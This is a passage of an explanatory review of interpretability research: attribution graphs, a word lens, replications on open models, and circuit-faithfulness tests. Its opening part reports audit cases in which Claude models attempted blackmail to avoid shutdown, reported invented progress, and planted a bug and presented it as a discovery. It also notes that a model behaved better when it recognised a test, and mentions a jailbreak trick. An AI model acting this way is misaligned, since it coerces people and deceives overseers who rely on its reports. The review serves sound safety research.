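Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens on cases from Anthropic's audits of its production models. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learned an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed words including "leverage" and "threatening", along with "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for words suggesting a test, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none before. Recognizing the test was therefore one cause of its good behavior, but it still did not attempt blackmail in the other 167 runs.

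In an audit of Opus 4.5, an auditor gave the model made-up search results claiming that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported invented progress instead. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while the model was reading the results, which suggests that the model took them for an attempt to manipulate it.

In the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, the model failed to find a bug in an operating-system kernel and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the readout as the model changed plans, and "fake" appeared before it had written anything about deception. The evidence in the Opus cases is weaker than in the Sonnet test because the researchers compared readouts with transcripts but did not check whether removing the words' directions would change the behavior. A word such as "panic" could also describe the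 situation in the text without influencing the decision.

The researchers also used the lens on the model with the hidden goal, so the two tools can be compared directly. "Reward" and "bias" were consistently among the lens's 25 highest-ranked words at the start of the model's answers, even to questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", and never appeared there in a version without the goal. An auditor could therefore have noticed something odd without first training a transcoder with 10 million features. But only the graphs separated the general goal from the direct habit of recommending chocolate.

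### Wider reach and shallower explanations

These two studies suggest that Anthropic's most prominent work has moved from circuits toward representations. The 2025 team had called its method a stepping stone, doubted that cross-layer transcoders were the best long-term way to describe a model, and thought it quite likely that it would turn to significantly different methods. But the two studies don't cover all of Anthropic's work, and the company had extended its graphs to attention in July 2025.

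The clearest gains are that the lens has worked on models up to Opus 4.6 and takes far less data to build. It needs only one matrix per layer, calculated from 1,000 prompts, whereas the transcoder for the much older Haiku was trained on about 16 billion tokens. The lens's output is also short enough to read at a glance, while Lindsey and colleagues found that a faithful description of Haiku's mechanisms would apparently need an "overwhelmingly large" causal graph.

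Whether coverage has improved is less clear, because the 70 percent success rate on hidden steps in Sonnet and Opus and the figure of insight into a quarter of prompts measure different things. A successful swap shows that one concept was part of the computation, and the researchers had chosen prompts that required a hidden step. The J-space also accounts for less than 10 percent of the variance in the model's activations. The rest includes much of what the model uses to write fluent text, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a well-practiced form of misbehavior might not pass through the J-space at all. The lens can also miss concepts that have no single-token name.

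Both approaches have led to predictions that came true. In 2025 the team studied a trick that got Haiku to begin answering a dangerous request before it recognized what it was being asked. The graph suggested that the model was more likely to change course at the start of a new sentence, so the researchers asked it to leave out punctuation, and the trick became somewhat more effective. In 2026 they reasoned that if a model uses the same representations for thinking and speaking, training it on what it would say when asked to reflect should also change its behavior when it isn't asked. They trained Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethical principles when interrupted, and its behavior improved in tasks without interruptions. Removing the new representations largely reversed the improvement. The second prediction is better evidence of general understanding because it covers a range of tasks rather than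 a single prompt, but researchers could make it without knowing any circuits.

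## Reproducing circuit tracing on open-weight models

Outsiders cannot rerun Anthropic's experiments on Haiku because the company published its graphs but not the model's weights or the 30-million-feature transcoder. They cannot check a feature's label against new text, repeat an intervention, or trace a prompt that Anthropic did not choose. This is a serious gap in the evidence because Anthropic chose the published cases from its successes.

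Researchers can instead apply the method to open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. A finding that recurs there is unlikely to be a quirk of one company's model, but a failure to replicate is harder to interpret because the model, the dictionary and often the procedure have all changed.

### Public tools and dictionaries

The main tool is circuit-tracer, a library released in May 2025. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), participants in the company's fellowship program led the project, working with Decode Research. Given a model and its transcoders, the library computes and displays an attribution graph, and lets users set features to any value to see how the output changes. It can trace Google's Gemma 2 2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, on free cloud hardware. The Neuronpedia website offers the same software, and its users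 had made more than 7,000 graphs by August 2025. In *Interpretability Orgs, Assemble!*, Lin (2025) announced that the site now supported interventions and graphs for Alibaba's Qwen3 4B.

The library is only useful for models that have transcoders. These are the main public sets, most of which appear in PyPI's *circuit-tracer*, the library's entry in the standard index of Python software:

| Open model | Per-layer transcoders | Cross-layer transcoders |
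|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Yes | 524,000 features |
| Gemma 2 2B | Yes | 426,000 and 2.5 million features |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 0.6B and 1.7B |
| gpt-oss 20B | None listed | Yes |
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 270M and 1B |

The Gemma 3 transcoders are part of Gemma Scope 2. The wider set for the 27-billion-parameter model has about 260,000 features in each of 62 layers, or 16 million in total. That is more than half as many as Anthropic trained for Haiku. But McDougall and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models. Because cross-layer features write to all later layers, the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers. A 16-layer model needs 136 decoder matrices, and a 62-layer model needs 1,953.

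In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a small cross-layer transcoder, with about a million features, on Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours, using eight Nvidia H100 chips and 300 million tokens of text. Compression reduced the storage needed for the model's activations from about 20 terabytes to 4. Other groups had released cross-layer transcoders for the same model, along with training code, in August 2025, although Draye and colleagues believe theirs is the first open-source code to train one on a model of this size. They report a replacement score of about 0.8, which is not directly comparable with Anthropic's scores because those come from different models and prompts.

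Training methods are still improving. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes a transcoder that divides a fixed number of active features among the layers depending on the token, instead of giving every layer the same number. Over 100 prompts, this raised the replacement score from 0.577 to 0.617 and completeness from 0.894 to 0.902.

### Which transcoders make better graphs

In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind published a joint review of their replications. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compared transcoders of roughly equal size on GPT-2 small, using 260 prompts. Cross-layer transcoders generally had higher replacement scores than per-layer ones, but the difference was not dramatic. This result is encouraging for work on larger open models, because most of them have only per-layer transcoders.

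The groups also found that a more accurate transcoder does not always produce a better graph. Skip transcoders add a linear path from the MLP layer's input to its output. On GPT-2, they reduced the reconstruction error but usually did not improve the replacement score, perhaps because the extra path passes on errors from earlier layers. On Llama 3.2 1B, they gave a small net benefit.

In another experiment, the groups fine-tuned a transcoder to make the replacement model's predictions match GPT-2's more closely. The gap between the predictions shrank from 0.33 to 0.20 on a standard measure, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705.

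### Two-step recall: reproduced

The Dallas result has replicated best. Given "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Gemma 2 2B activated features for Texas and then features for saying "Austin". The graph also contained direct shortcuts from Dallas to Austin, like those in Haiku. Since the model came from a different company and the transcoders were a simpler type, neither the intermediate step nor the shortcut is likely to be specific to Claude.

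The method has also produced new findings on open models. In Llama 3.2 1B, researchers found features that track where a clause ends. These help determine how the model interprets "Because the suspect changed the file", which could continue with "he was arrested" or "was discarded", and intervening on them changed the continuation. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a version of Gemma 3 4B that accepts images, though human experts still had to derive the final circuits from the graphs.

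These replications use models other than Claude, but they are not entirely independent of Anthropic. Two of the original papers' lead authors also led the August 2025 review, and Anthropic fellows built the library that most of the later studies use.

### Arithmetic: partly reproduced

Goodfire tested the method on a mechanism that researchers had already studied. In 2023 Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien examined how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. They found neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones.

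In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features on the same model. It built a graph for the 1711 prompt and selected the features with the most influence on the most likely answers. Then it varied the starting year across about 100 prompts and measured how strongly each feature promoted each possible end year.

The graph correctly showed information flowing from "11" to the position where the model predicts the answer. Several influential features were active just before the larger number in a sequence, in one case a date in Roman numerals. Goodfire found these without the laborious custom experiments used in the 2023 study.

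The comparison itself gave less clear results. The feature with the most influence on the answer "18" promoted high numbers, especially those above 60, almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 90. Other features were too narrow. One had an effect only for starting years from 6 to 14, and another only for 11. The team also found features with no counterpart in the 2023 account, including one that promoted even numbers after odd ones and one that favored small numbers, the opposite of what this task requires.

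Goodfire used the same model as the 2023 study, so the model's size cannot explain the differences. The dictionary may be one cause, since training for sparsity may favor many special cases over one general rule. Selecting features from a single prompt may be another, and Goodfire suggested that combining several prompts might give a cleaner circuit. Some of the unexpected features could also be real parts of the circuit, since the 2023 account was partial.

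The August 2025 review describes a similar problem with addition. Other researchers have found evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry, but attribution graphs for the same task show features for particular combinations of inputs, like entries in a lookup table. The review attributes this to the transcoders' training objective, which rewards preserving information but not its geometry. A graph could therefore accurately describe how a model computes 57 + 39 and still reveal little about how it adds in general.

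### Planning: dependent on scale

Haiku's rhyme planning has been the hardest result to reproduce. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) looked for planning in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They required evidence of both forward and backward planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a future word causes the model to produce that word later. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words leading up to the planned word so that it fits.

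Their simplest test asks a model to complete "Someone who handles financial records is". To choose "an" over "a", the model has to anticipate "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an", doing so in more than 80 percent of the cases that called for it.

Hanna and Ameisen then used per-layer transcoders to find features for the planned word:

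- Switching these features off made the models worse at choosing "an".
- Multiplying them by five on examples the models had got wrong greatly improved the results, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Multiplying random features did not.
- Multiplying them while freezing all other features had much less effect. The planned word therefore seems to act partly through intermediate features for saying "a" or "an".

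This is good evidence of planning, but only one word ahead. To test for longer plans, the researchers collected 985 first lines of couplets. The largest model rhymed about 60 percent of the time. Its graphs usually showed it writing most of the second line with little planning, then, near the end, attending back to the end of the first line for the rhyming sound.

When the researchers replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those from another couplet, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time. The words leading up to it also changed, but they did not make the new rhyme more likely. The larger models therefore planned forward but showed no strong sign of planning backward. The rule for identifying rhyme features missed many of them, which may partly explain this negative result.

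Studies using other tools also suggest that scale matters. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes to predict the rhyming word from activations at the line break. Their advantage over probes at the first token of the new line grew from 0.11 in Gemma 3 1B to 0.38 in the 27B model. But a probe can find information that the model does not use. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a probe could predict later terms of the sequence 0, 2, 4, 6 in a model that does no planning.

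Models of similar size can give different results. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports a feature in Gemma 2 9B that is active on words rhyming with "night" and on the line break after them. Steering there can change the coming rhyme. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B does not distinguish between rhymes at the line break.

### Below three billion parameters: not reproduced

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) tested the most specific part of the Haiku result, that steering changed the planned rhyme only at the line break. It used four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and six public cross-layer transcoders, on one consumer graphics card. Jacopin searched for features whose output directions matched rhyming words, rather than starting from attribution graphs, so he could have missed more abstract plans.

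In one experiment, Jacopin steered Gemma 2 2B by injecting a word at the line break, then let it write the next line. The injected word began the line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme at the end stayed the same. One typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", where "around" was the injected word and "out" fitted the original rhyme.

Jacopin then ran a test that needs no transcoder. He took pairs of poems identical except for the last word before the line break, which set a different rhyme in each poem. He copied all of Gemma's activations at the line break, at every layer, from one poem into the other. The model switched to the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the intervention. This difference could easily be chance. The experiment could have detected an effect on as few as 1.4 percent of lines.

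A poor dictionary cannot explain this result, at least for Gemma 2 2B. The most likely explanation is that the model is too small to plan a rhyme this far ahead. Jacopin more cautiously calls his finding a boundary condition, not a refutation of the work on Haiku.

Dictionaries did affect how strongly he could steer the models. When he intervened just before the rhyming word, the injected word's probability reached 0.48 in Gemma and 0.85 in Llama 3.2 1B. With the newer transcoders for Qwen3, it never exceeded 0.000005. In another Qwen3 test, injecting a different feature raised the probability 33,860-fold instead of 3.5-fold. A researcher who tried only one transcoder and one feature could easily have reached the wrong conclusion about these models. Anthropic did not publish the steering strength for its line-break experiment, so anyone repeating it has to find a suitable value.

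### Distance from the frontier

The replications reviewed in August 2025 used models with at most 4 billion parameters. In April 2026, Hanna and Ameisen studied models with up to 14 billion parameters, in what they called the largest study of feature circuits on open models so far. Transcoders for Gemma 3 27B had been available since December 2025, and McDougall and colleagues demonstrate safety-related features and circuits in that model online.

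*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (Uddin, Alam and Pasha, 2026) reports extracting circuits from models as large as Llama 70B. The work does not replicate Anthropic's method at that size, because its "transcoders" reconstruct a layer's own activations, which makes them closer to sparse autoencoders, and its circuits leave out attention heads.

During 2026, researchers traced larger open models than before, but mostly with transcoders no larger than those available at the end of 2025. AI companies do not disclose the sizes of their frontier models, so the size gap between those models and the traced ones is not known exactly. Jacopin estimates that even the lightweight Haiku is 100 to 1,000 times the size of the models he tested. Frontier models also improved considerably during the year, so there is little reason to think that the gap in capability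 narrowed.

This limits which findings outsiders can check. Hanna and Ameisen did not try to reproduce Anthropic's work on misleading written reasoning because Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters perform poorly on such complex tasks. Their study therefore leaves some of the results most relevant to safety untested.

Other work in 2026 could make larger replications easier. The research group OpenMOSS added interpretable attention components to the graphs, which Neuronpedia now supports for Qwen3 1.7B. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes how a language model can label and group features instead of a person, though the method was tested on only 15 reference graphs from one model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (ICML 2026) presents a way to trace circuits without transcoders. In a subject-verb agreement test, a circuit of about 100 ordinary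 MLP neurons was enough to control the model's behavior. If that holds for harder tasks, researchers could trace a new open model without first training millions of features for it.

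## Whether the circuits found are the ones the model uses

A graph that other researchers can reproduce may still misdescribe how the model works. For example, one network might multiply by repeated addition and another digit by digit, with both giving the same answers. An explanation of the first network could then predict every answer the second gives while describing the wrong computation.

### A two-step circuit rewritten as one step

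Researchers built a case with a known right answer by writing the weights of a tiny network by hand. It takes four inputs, each +1 for true or −1 for false, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first of the network's two MLP layers has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a is true and b is false, e is 1 − (−1) − 1 = 1. In every other case e is 0. Neuron f detects the reverse case, so e + f is 1 exactly when a XOR b is true, and g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has one neuron:

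i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

This is 1 if both XORs are true and 0 otherwise. The true circuit therefore has two steps. It computes e, f, g and h from the inputs, then computes i from those four.

The researchers then trained a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to later layers as well as their own, on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the output of both layers perfectly, but under enough sparsity pressure its second-layer features were never active. Eight first-layer features produced all of the output. Four of them responded to the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and wrote the correct values for both layers. The other four responded when one of the XORs was false. In the learned circuit, the inputs produce e, f, g and h and separately produce i, so the circuit omits the original model's connection from the four intermediate neurons to i.

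The sparsity penalty favors this rewrite because an extra connection adds much less to the penalty than an extra feature does. Each feature's penalty is λ · tanh(c · ‖d‖ · a), where c is a constant, a is the feature's activation and ‖d‖ is the length of the vector formed by concatenating all its decoder vectors. Suppose c · a is 2 and a feature writes a vector of length 1 to its own layer. Its penalty is λ · tanh(2), or 0.964λ. If it also writes a vector of length 1 to the next layer, ‖d‖ rises to √2 and the penalty to 0.993λ, an increase of 0.029λ. A separate feature of the same size in the next layer would add 0.964λ, about 33 times as much.

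Per-layer transcoders, whose features write only to their own layer, kept the second step when the researchers trained them on the same network. An intervention shows which account is right, which the outputs alone cannot do. If the researchers stop e, f, g and h from reaching the second layer, the real network can no longer compute whether the expression is true, although the learned circuit implies that this should make no difference.

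Agreement on outputs is weak evidence that a dictionary has found the right steps. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a circuit present in larger models was missing from one with 0.6 billion parameters. The paper rules out a poor decomposition as the reason because the replacement model agreed with the original on 98.7 percent of tokens, but the Boolean transcoder left out a step even with 100 percent agreement.

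### Signs of rewriting in language models

The Boolean network makes a shortcut easy because a few features can cover every combination of inputs that matters. With ten XORs instead of two, 1,024 combinations would make the expression true, and a lookup table would need far more features. A transcoder trained on a real language model might therefore have to keep more of the intermediate steps.

The same researchers looked for signs of rewriting in GPT-2 small by training cross-layer and per-layer transcoders under otherwise matched conditions. The cross-layer transcoders often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In graphs for several dozen prompts on Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the cross-layer features' contribution to the output came from the first two layers. With per-layer transcoders,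 the contribution built up steadily through the model.

Gemma has memorized the MIT software license, and after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" it predicts "sell". The per-layer graph of this prediction contained features for selling and features for lists of present-tense verbs. The verb features were also active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls. Steering against them changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented license. The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to the verb features and made the prediction look like pure memorization.

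This evidence is suggestive, but nobody knows the true circuit for the license, and Gemma may actually use a lookup table there. The two Gemma dictionaries also came from different teams, so other differences in training could explain some of the disagreement. The GPT-2 comparison avoids that problem, but it shows only where features are active, which is indirect evidence about missing steps.

If the bias is real, it removes intermediate steps and adds shortcuts. That makes the Texas step in Haiku's answer about Dallas more credible, since it appeared despite the bias, and the direct edge from Dallas to Austin more suspect. But a similar shortcut appeared in Gemma 2 2B with per-layer transcoders, which is some evidence that such edges are not just a product of cross-layer training.

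### Self-repair

Ablation is the obvious way to check a doubtful graph, but the rest of the network often compensates for it. When Wang and colleagues removed the attention heads in GPT-2 small that copy the correct name to the output, backup heads took over much of the copying. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) similarly found that ablating one attention layer in a model similar to DeepMind's Chinchilla substantially increased a later attention layer's influence on the output. The researchers had trained the model without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout could not be why the model had learned to compensate.

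Some of this compensation requires no backup. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) describes an early component that raises a token's score and a later one that partly cancels it. Suppose the early component adds 10 and the later one responds by subtracting 7. Ablating the early component also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 3, and researchers would underestimate the early component's direct contribution by 70 percent. The study also found that the model's usual rescaling of the residual stream makes up for part of an ablated head's effect.

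Backup parts complicate tests of necessity, which ask whether a behavior disappears when a part is removed. A part can look unimportant because a backup compensates for its loss, and the backup looks unimportant while the main part is intact. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), ordinary ablation barely beat chance at identifying GPT-2 small's eight known backup heads, with an AUC of 0.60 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Measuring how much each head's importance grew after the main heads were removed raised the AUC to 0.94.

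Tests of sufficiency can instead overstate a circuit's effect, because they keep the proposed circuit and ablate everything else, including any components that normally work against it. In the example above, a circuit with the early component but not the later one would raise the score by 10, more than three times as much as the full model does. It would seem more than sufficient even though it lacked part of the mechanism.

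Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair is more regular than it looks. They studied how four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. One or two neurons carried just over half of each model's verdict. Instead of only deleting that signal, the researchers varied its strength λ from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (the value for the opposite answer), and measured the contribution E of later components:

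E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the signal, and γ is how strongly the component responds to the signal. A component with negative γ is called a counterweight because it opposes the signal, even in the intact model. Ablating the signal reveals this opposition by removing what causes it. Of 81 later components, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the results at intermediate strengths fairly well, explaining 65 to 91 percent of the variance, depending on the model.

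If this holds more widely, researchers can include self-repair in a circuit, and it is a less serious obstacle than DeepMind's team suggested. But Ahmad and colleagues chose components that write words related to truth and falsity, and most of their evidence comes from one task. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same rule.

### Scores that depend on the test

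Faithfulness scores also depend on how researchers carry out the ablation. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the Mary-and-John circuit, which had originally scored 87 percent. Replacing activations with those from a single other prompt, instead of with an average, lowered the score. Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads raised it, to a median well over 100 percent when they followed the circuit's stated token positions. Scores also varied widely between prompts under a single method, so a circuit could score well on average and still behave quite differently from the model on many prompts.

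Miller and colleagues also tested a network compiled from a short program, so its algorithm was known. The program computes what proportion of the preceding characters are the letter x. One connection carries only information about each token's position, which is the same for every input. The connection looks unnecessary when researchers swap in activations from another input, which leaves this information intact, but essential when they set the activations to zero, which destroys it. Miller and colleagues conclude that there is no single best circuit for a set of prompts until researchers specify the ablation, since that choice partly determines what task the circuit has to perform.

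The closest thing to a large ground-truth test in 2026 is *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* by Geng, Zhang and colleagues. They used ten small networks from InterpBench, a 2024 benchmark of partly synthetic models with known circuits, and four tasks on pretrained models with published circuits. For each task, they compared circuits of equal size to test whether those with better faithfulness scores also matched the full model's answers more often on new prompts or, for a task about years, gave more valid answers.

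The worse of two circuits often got the higher score. Among circuits that four automated methods found in the pretrained models, this happened in 13 to 24 percent of pairs when ablated activations were replaced with activations from other prompts. When they were replaced with zeros, the rate across methods was 41 percent. The InterpBench rates were lower, at 9 percent with activations from other prompts and 29 percent with zeros. But on one InterpBench task, ablating with zeros gave the worse circuit the higher score in 72 percent of comparisons between the known circuit and an altered one. In those cases, the higher-scoring circuit matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often, on average, than the other circuit.

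Most errors with activations from other prompts were much smaller. When Geng and colleagues altered the published circuits, the median loss from a wrong choice was one percentage point, although the loss was at least five points for 333 of 2,879 wrong choices. They also judge which circuit is better by behavior under ablation, so a circuit could do well and still use different steps from the model.

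They traced many of the errors to changes in the model around the circuit. In 100 selected cases, they restored some of the original model's signals outside the two circuits and left the circuits unchanged. This reversed the wrong choice in 96 of them, including on prompts they had not used to find the repair.

### Many explanations of the same network

Even if one explanation scores perfectly, others might too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. They checked every possible circuit in it and found 85 that reproduced its behavior perfectly. Each circuit had an average of about 536 consistent ways to assign logic gates to its neurons, giving more than 45,000 explanations in all. Most were incompatible, because they described different algorithms or put the same algorithm in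 different places.

The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it inside the network. They tested two algorithms for XOR and found 159 perfect matches, with some for each. The matches passed interchange tests. In these tests, researchers replace an intermediate value with its value on another input and check that the network's output changes the way the algorithm's output would.

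As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates reduced the number, though the effect leveled off after about four gates. Language models learn a huge number of tasks, which may constrain their circuits more, but this experiment can't show by how much.

Studies of larger models also find alternative circuits, but their findings differ on how much the alternatives matter. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports circuits with different structures that perform the same function in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, so the choice of circuit may matter little for understanding that function. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), however, found that reasonable changes in the analysis produced circuits that were not interchangeable. *Are Causal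 Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected neuron groups in three families of models and found that alternatives were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect more than one circuit for the same behavior. A large model has so many possible subsets of connections that some with little overlap will produce nearly the same output. If the model's top answer scores well above the others, these small differences in output will not change it.

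Méloux and colleagues discuss whether it matters that more than one explanation can fit the same model. Classical mechanics has two standard formulations that describe the world differently but make the same predictions, and physicists use both. Someone who only wants to predict or control a model could likewise accept any explanation that works. This is less satisfactory for an auditor checking a model for a hidden goal, because two explanations that agree on the test prompts may differ on whether the model has one.

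### When the translation does the work

To test whether a network implements an algorithm, researchers need a map from its activations to the algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if this map can be arbitrarily complicated, almost any algorithm will match almost any network. Their theorem assumes that:

- the possible inputs are countable;
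- every layer preserves all the information about the input;
- some setting of each layer's activations can produce any desired output;
- the network is large enough to lay out the algorithm's steps in order;
- the network solves the task.

Roughly, the second assumption means the map can recover the input and compute any variable the algorithm uses. The third means it can produce activations that make the network give the required answer after an interchange. The map can therefore carry out the algorithm itself, regardless of what the network was computing.

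Sutter and colleagues found that an algorithm can pass interchange tests on a network that cannot solve the task. An algorithm for the Mary-and-John task got perfect scores on Pythia models with random weights. They also matched it to small trained models that had failed to learn the task.

These maps failed on names missing from their training data, so testing on new kinds of input can expose at least some false matches. Restricting the maps to linear ones also helped, because their scores then followed the model's real performance during training much more closely and came near to perfect only once training was complete. Circuit tracing looks for features as directions in activation space, so the theorem does not directly undermine it. But this approach assumes that models store information linearly, and researchers have found some concepts that models appear to store nonlinearly.

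### What the available checks can rule out

A correct prediction about new behavior is better evidence than a high score on the data used to find the explanation, provided that rival explanations predict something different. In the Boolean network, cutting the connection between the layers would distinguish between the explanations, while testing another true-or-false input would not.

Agreement between methods is useful if the methods could fail in different ways. Geng and colleagues scored each circuit on three measures, and in 1,354 comparisons of automatically found circuits from pretrained models, all three gave the worse circuit the better score. The measures used the same ablations, so they shared a distortion. A cross-layer transcoder and a method that does not train a dictionary have less in common, so their agreement is stronger evidence.

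Statistical tests, such as those researchers earlier applied to six published circuits, can show whether a circuit does better than chance. *MechRL* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to find circuits, checks whether the circuit contains the parts that people found earlier, whether ablating it destroys the behavior, and whether a random circuit of the same size does worse. The random circuit is a sensible control, but beating it does not rule out that another carefully chosen circuit works equally well. The comparison with earlier findings can also mislead if those findings came from a different kind of ablation.

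Training might discourage rewriting by penalizing each layer's decoder vector separately, so that writing to two layers is penalized about as much as using two features. One researcher who tried this on Qwen3 saw little change in how active features were spread across layers. Another option is to let features write only to the next few layers. This would also reduce the resources needed for training, since an 80-layer model would need about 400 decoder matrices with a five-layer limit, instead of 3,240. But a feature could still skip a step within its five layers.

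### Claims about production models

Among the published findings on Claude, the intermediate Texas step has the strongest support. It passed an intervention test on Haiku itself and reappeared in Gemma with per-layer transcoders. Interventions with two different tools also support rhyme planning, though they were done on different Claude models, and neither set of experiments confirms every connection in the original graph.

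The evidence on addition is more mixed. The label of the 6-and-9 feature stayed accurate on new text, but no one has tested whether Haiku adds using separate features for particular pairs of digits.

Claims that a step is missing, such as the calculation absent from Haiku's cosine graph, are even weaker. That graph was visibly incomplete, but the Boolean transcoder omitted a step without any reconstruction error that would have revealed the omission. Outside researchers cannot train a per-layer transcoder on Haiku to check whether missing steps reappear.

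## Small networks that have been explained completely

Researchers have come much closer to fully explaining tiny networks trained on a single mathematical task than to fully explaining Haiku. They know the right answers to these tasks in advance and can often test every possible input. Nobody can say how much an attribution graph of Haiku leaves out, because there is no complete explanation to compare it with.

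### Adding modulo 113

The best-known example is a network that does modular addition. Adding modulo 113 means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on a fraction of the 12,769 possible sums. The network memorized its training examples and, long afterward, abruptly began to get new sums right, a pattern researchers call grokking.

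It had learned to add by rotation, as on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 hours is a turn of 270 degrees and 5 hours is a turn of 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, so the hand points to 2. Full turns drop out, just as multiples of 12 do when we take a remainder. The network does this on circles with 113 positions, using several rates of turning, or frequencies. For a frequency k, write w = 2πk/113. The algorithm is then:

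1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b.
2. The attention and MLP layers add the two rotations, using the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each candidate answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc), and the network adds up the results for all its frequencies.

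The cosine in the last step reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. With a single frequency, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, so a small error could change the outcome. A wrong answer that scores well at one frequency usually scores badly at others, so using several frequencies widens the gap between the right answer and the best wrong one. The main network in the study used five.

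The evidence for this account is unusually thorough. The matrix that converts MLP activations into scores for the 113 answers has only about ten directions that matter, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along those directions, the MLP activations are approximately cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), as the second step requires. When the researchers replaced parts of the network with the formulas, its performance did not drop and sometimes improved. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), summarizing the work, describes remnants of memorized answers interfering with the general algorithm, which would explain the improvement.

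Using this explanation, Nanda and colleagues measured how far the rotation machinery had developed at each stage of training. They found that it was forming well before the network began to get new sums right, which was not visible in the network's outputs. They concluded that it is possible to "fully reverse engineer trained networks". Less than three years later, Nanda's team at DeepMind gave up that goal for large models.

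### Other networks, other algorithms

The explanation does not hold for every network trained to add. Later in 2023, Zhong and colleagues named the rotation method the "clock" algorithm and found networks using another, which they called the "pizza". A pizza network averages the positions of the two numbers instead of adding their rotations. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7. Doubling that angle gives 14, or 2 o'clock. The method fails for 3 and 9, which are opposite each other, because their midpoint is the center of the clock and has no direction. The score for an answer therefore carries an extra factor that depends on how far apart the inputs are:

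score = |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

Other frequencies compensate for the weak spots, so the network can still answer correctly. A single network can also run several algorithms in parallel, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024).

Researchers then argued over how far the explanation generalizes. The numbers in modular addition form a group, which is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them and a way to undo every combination. The 120 ways to shuffle five cards also form a group, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. *A Toy Model of Universality* proposed that networks learn all such tasks in the same way, by representing each element a as a matrix ρ(a), multiplying the matrices for the two inputs, and scoring each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹. If c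 is the right answer, this product is the identity matrix and the trace is at its maximum. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the clock algorithm is a special case.

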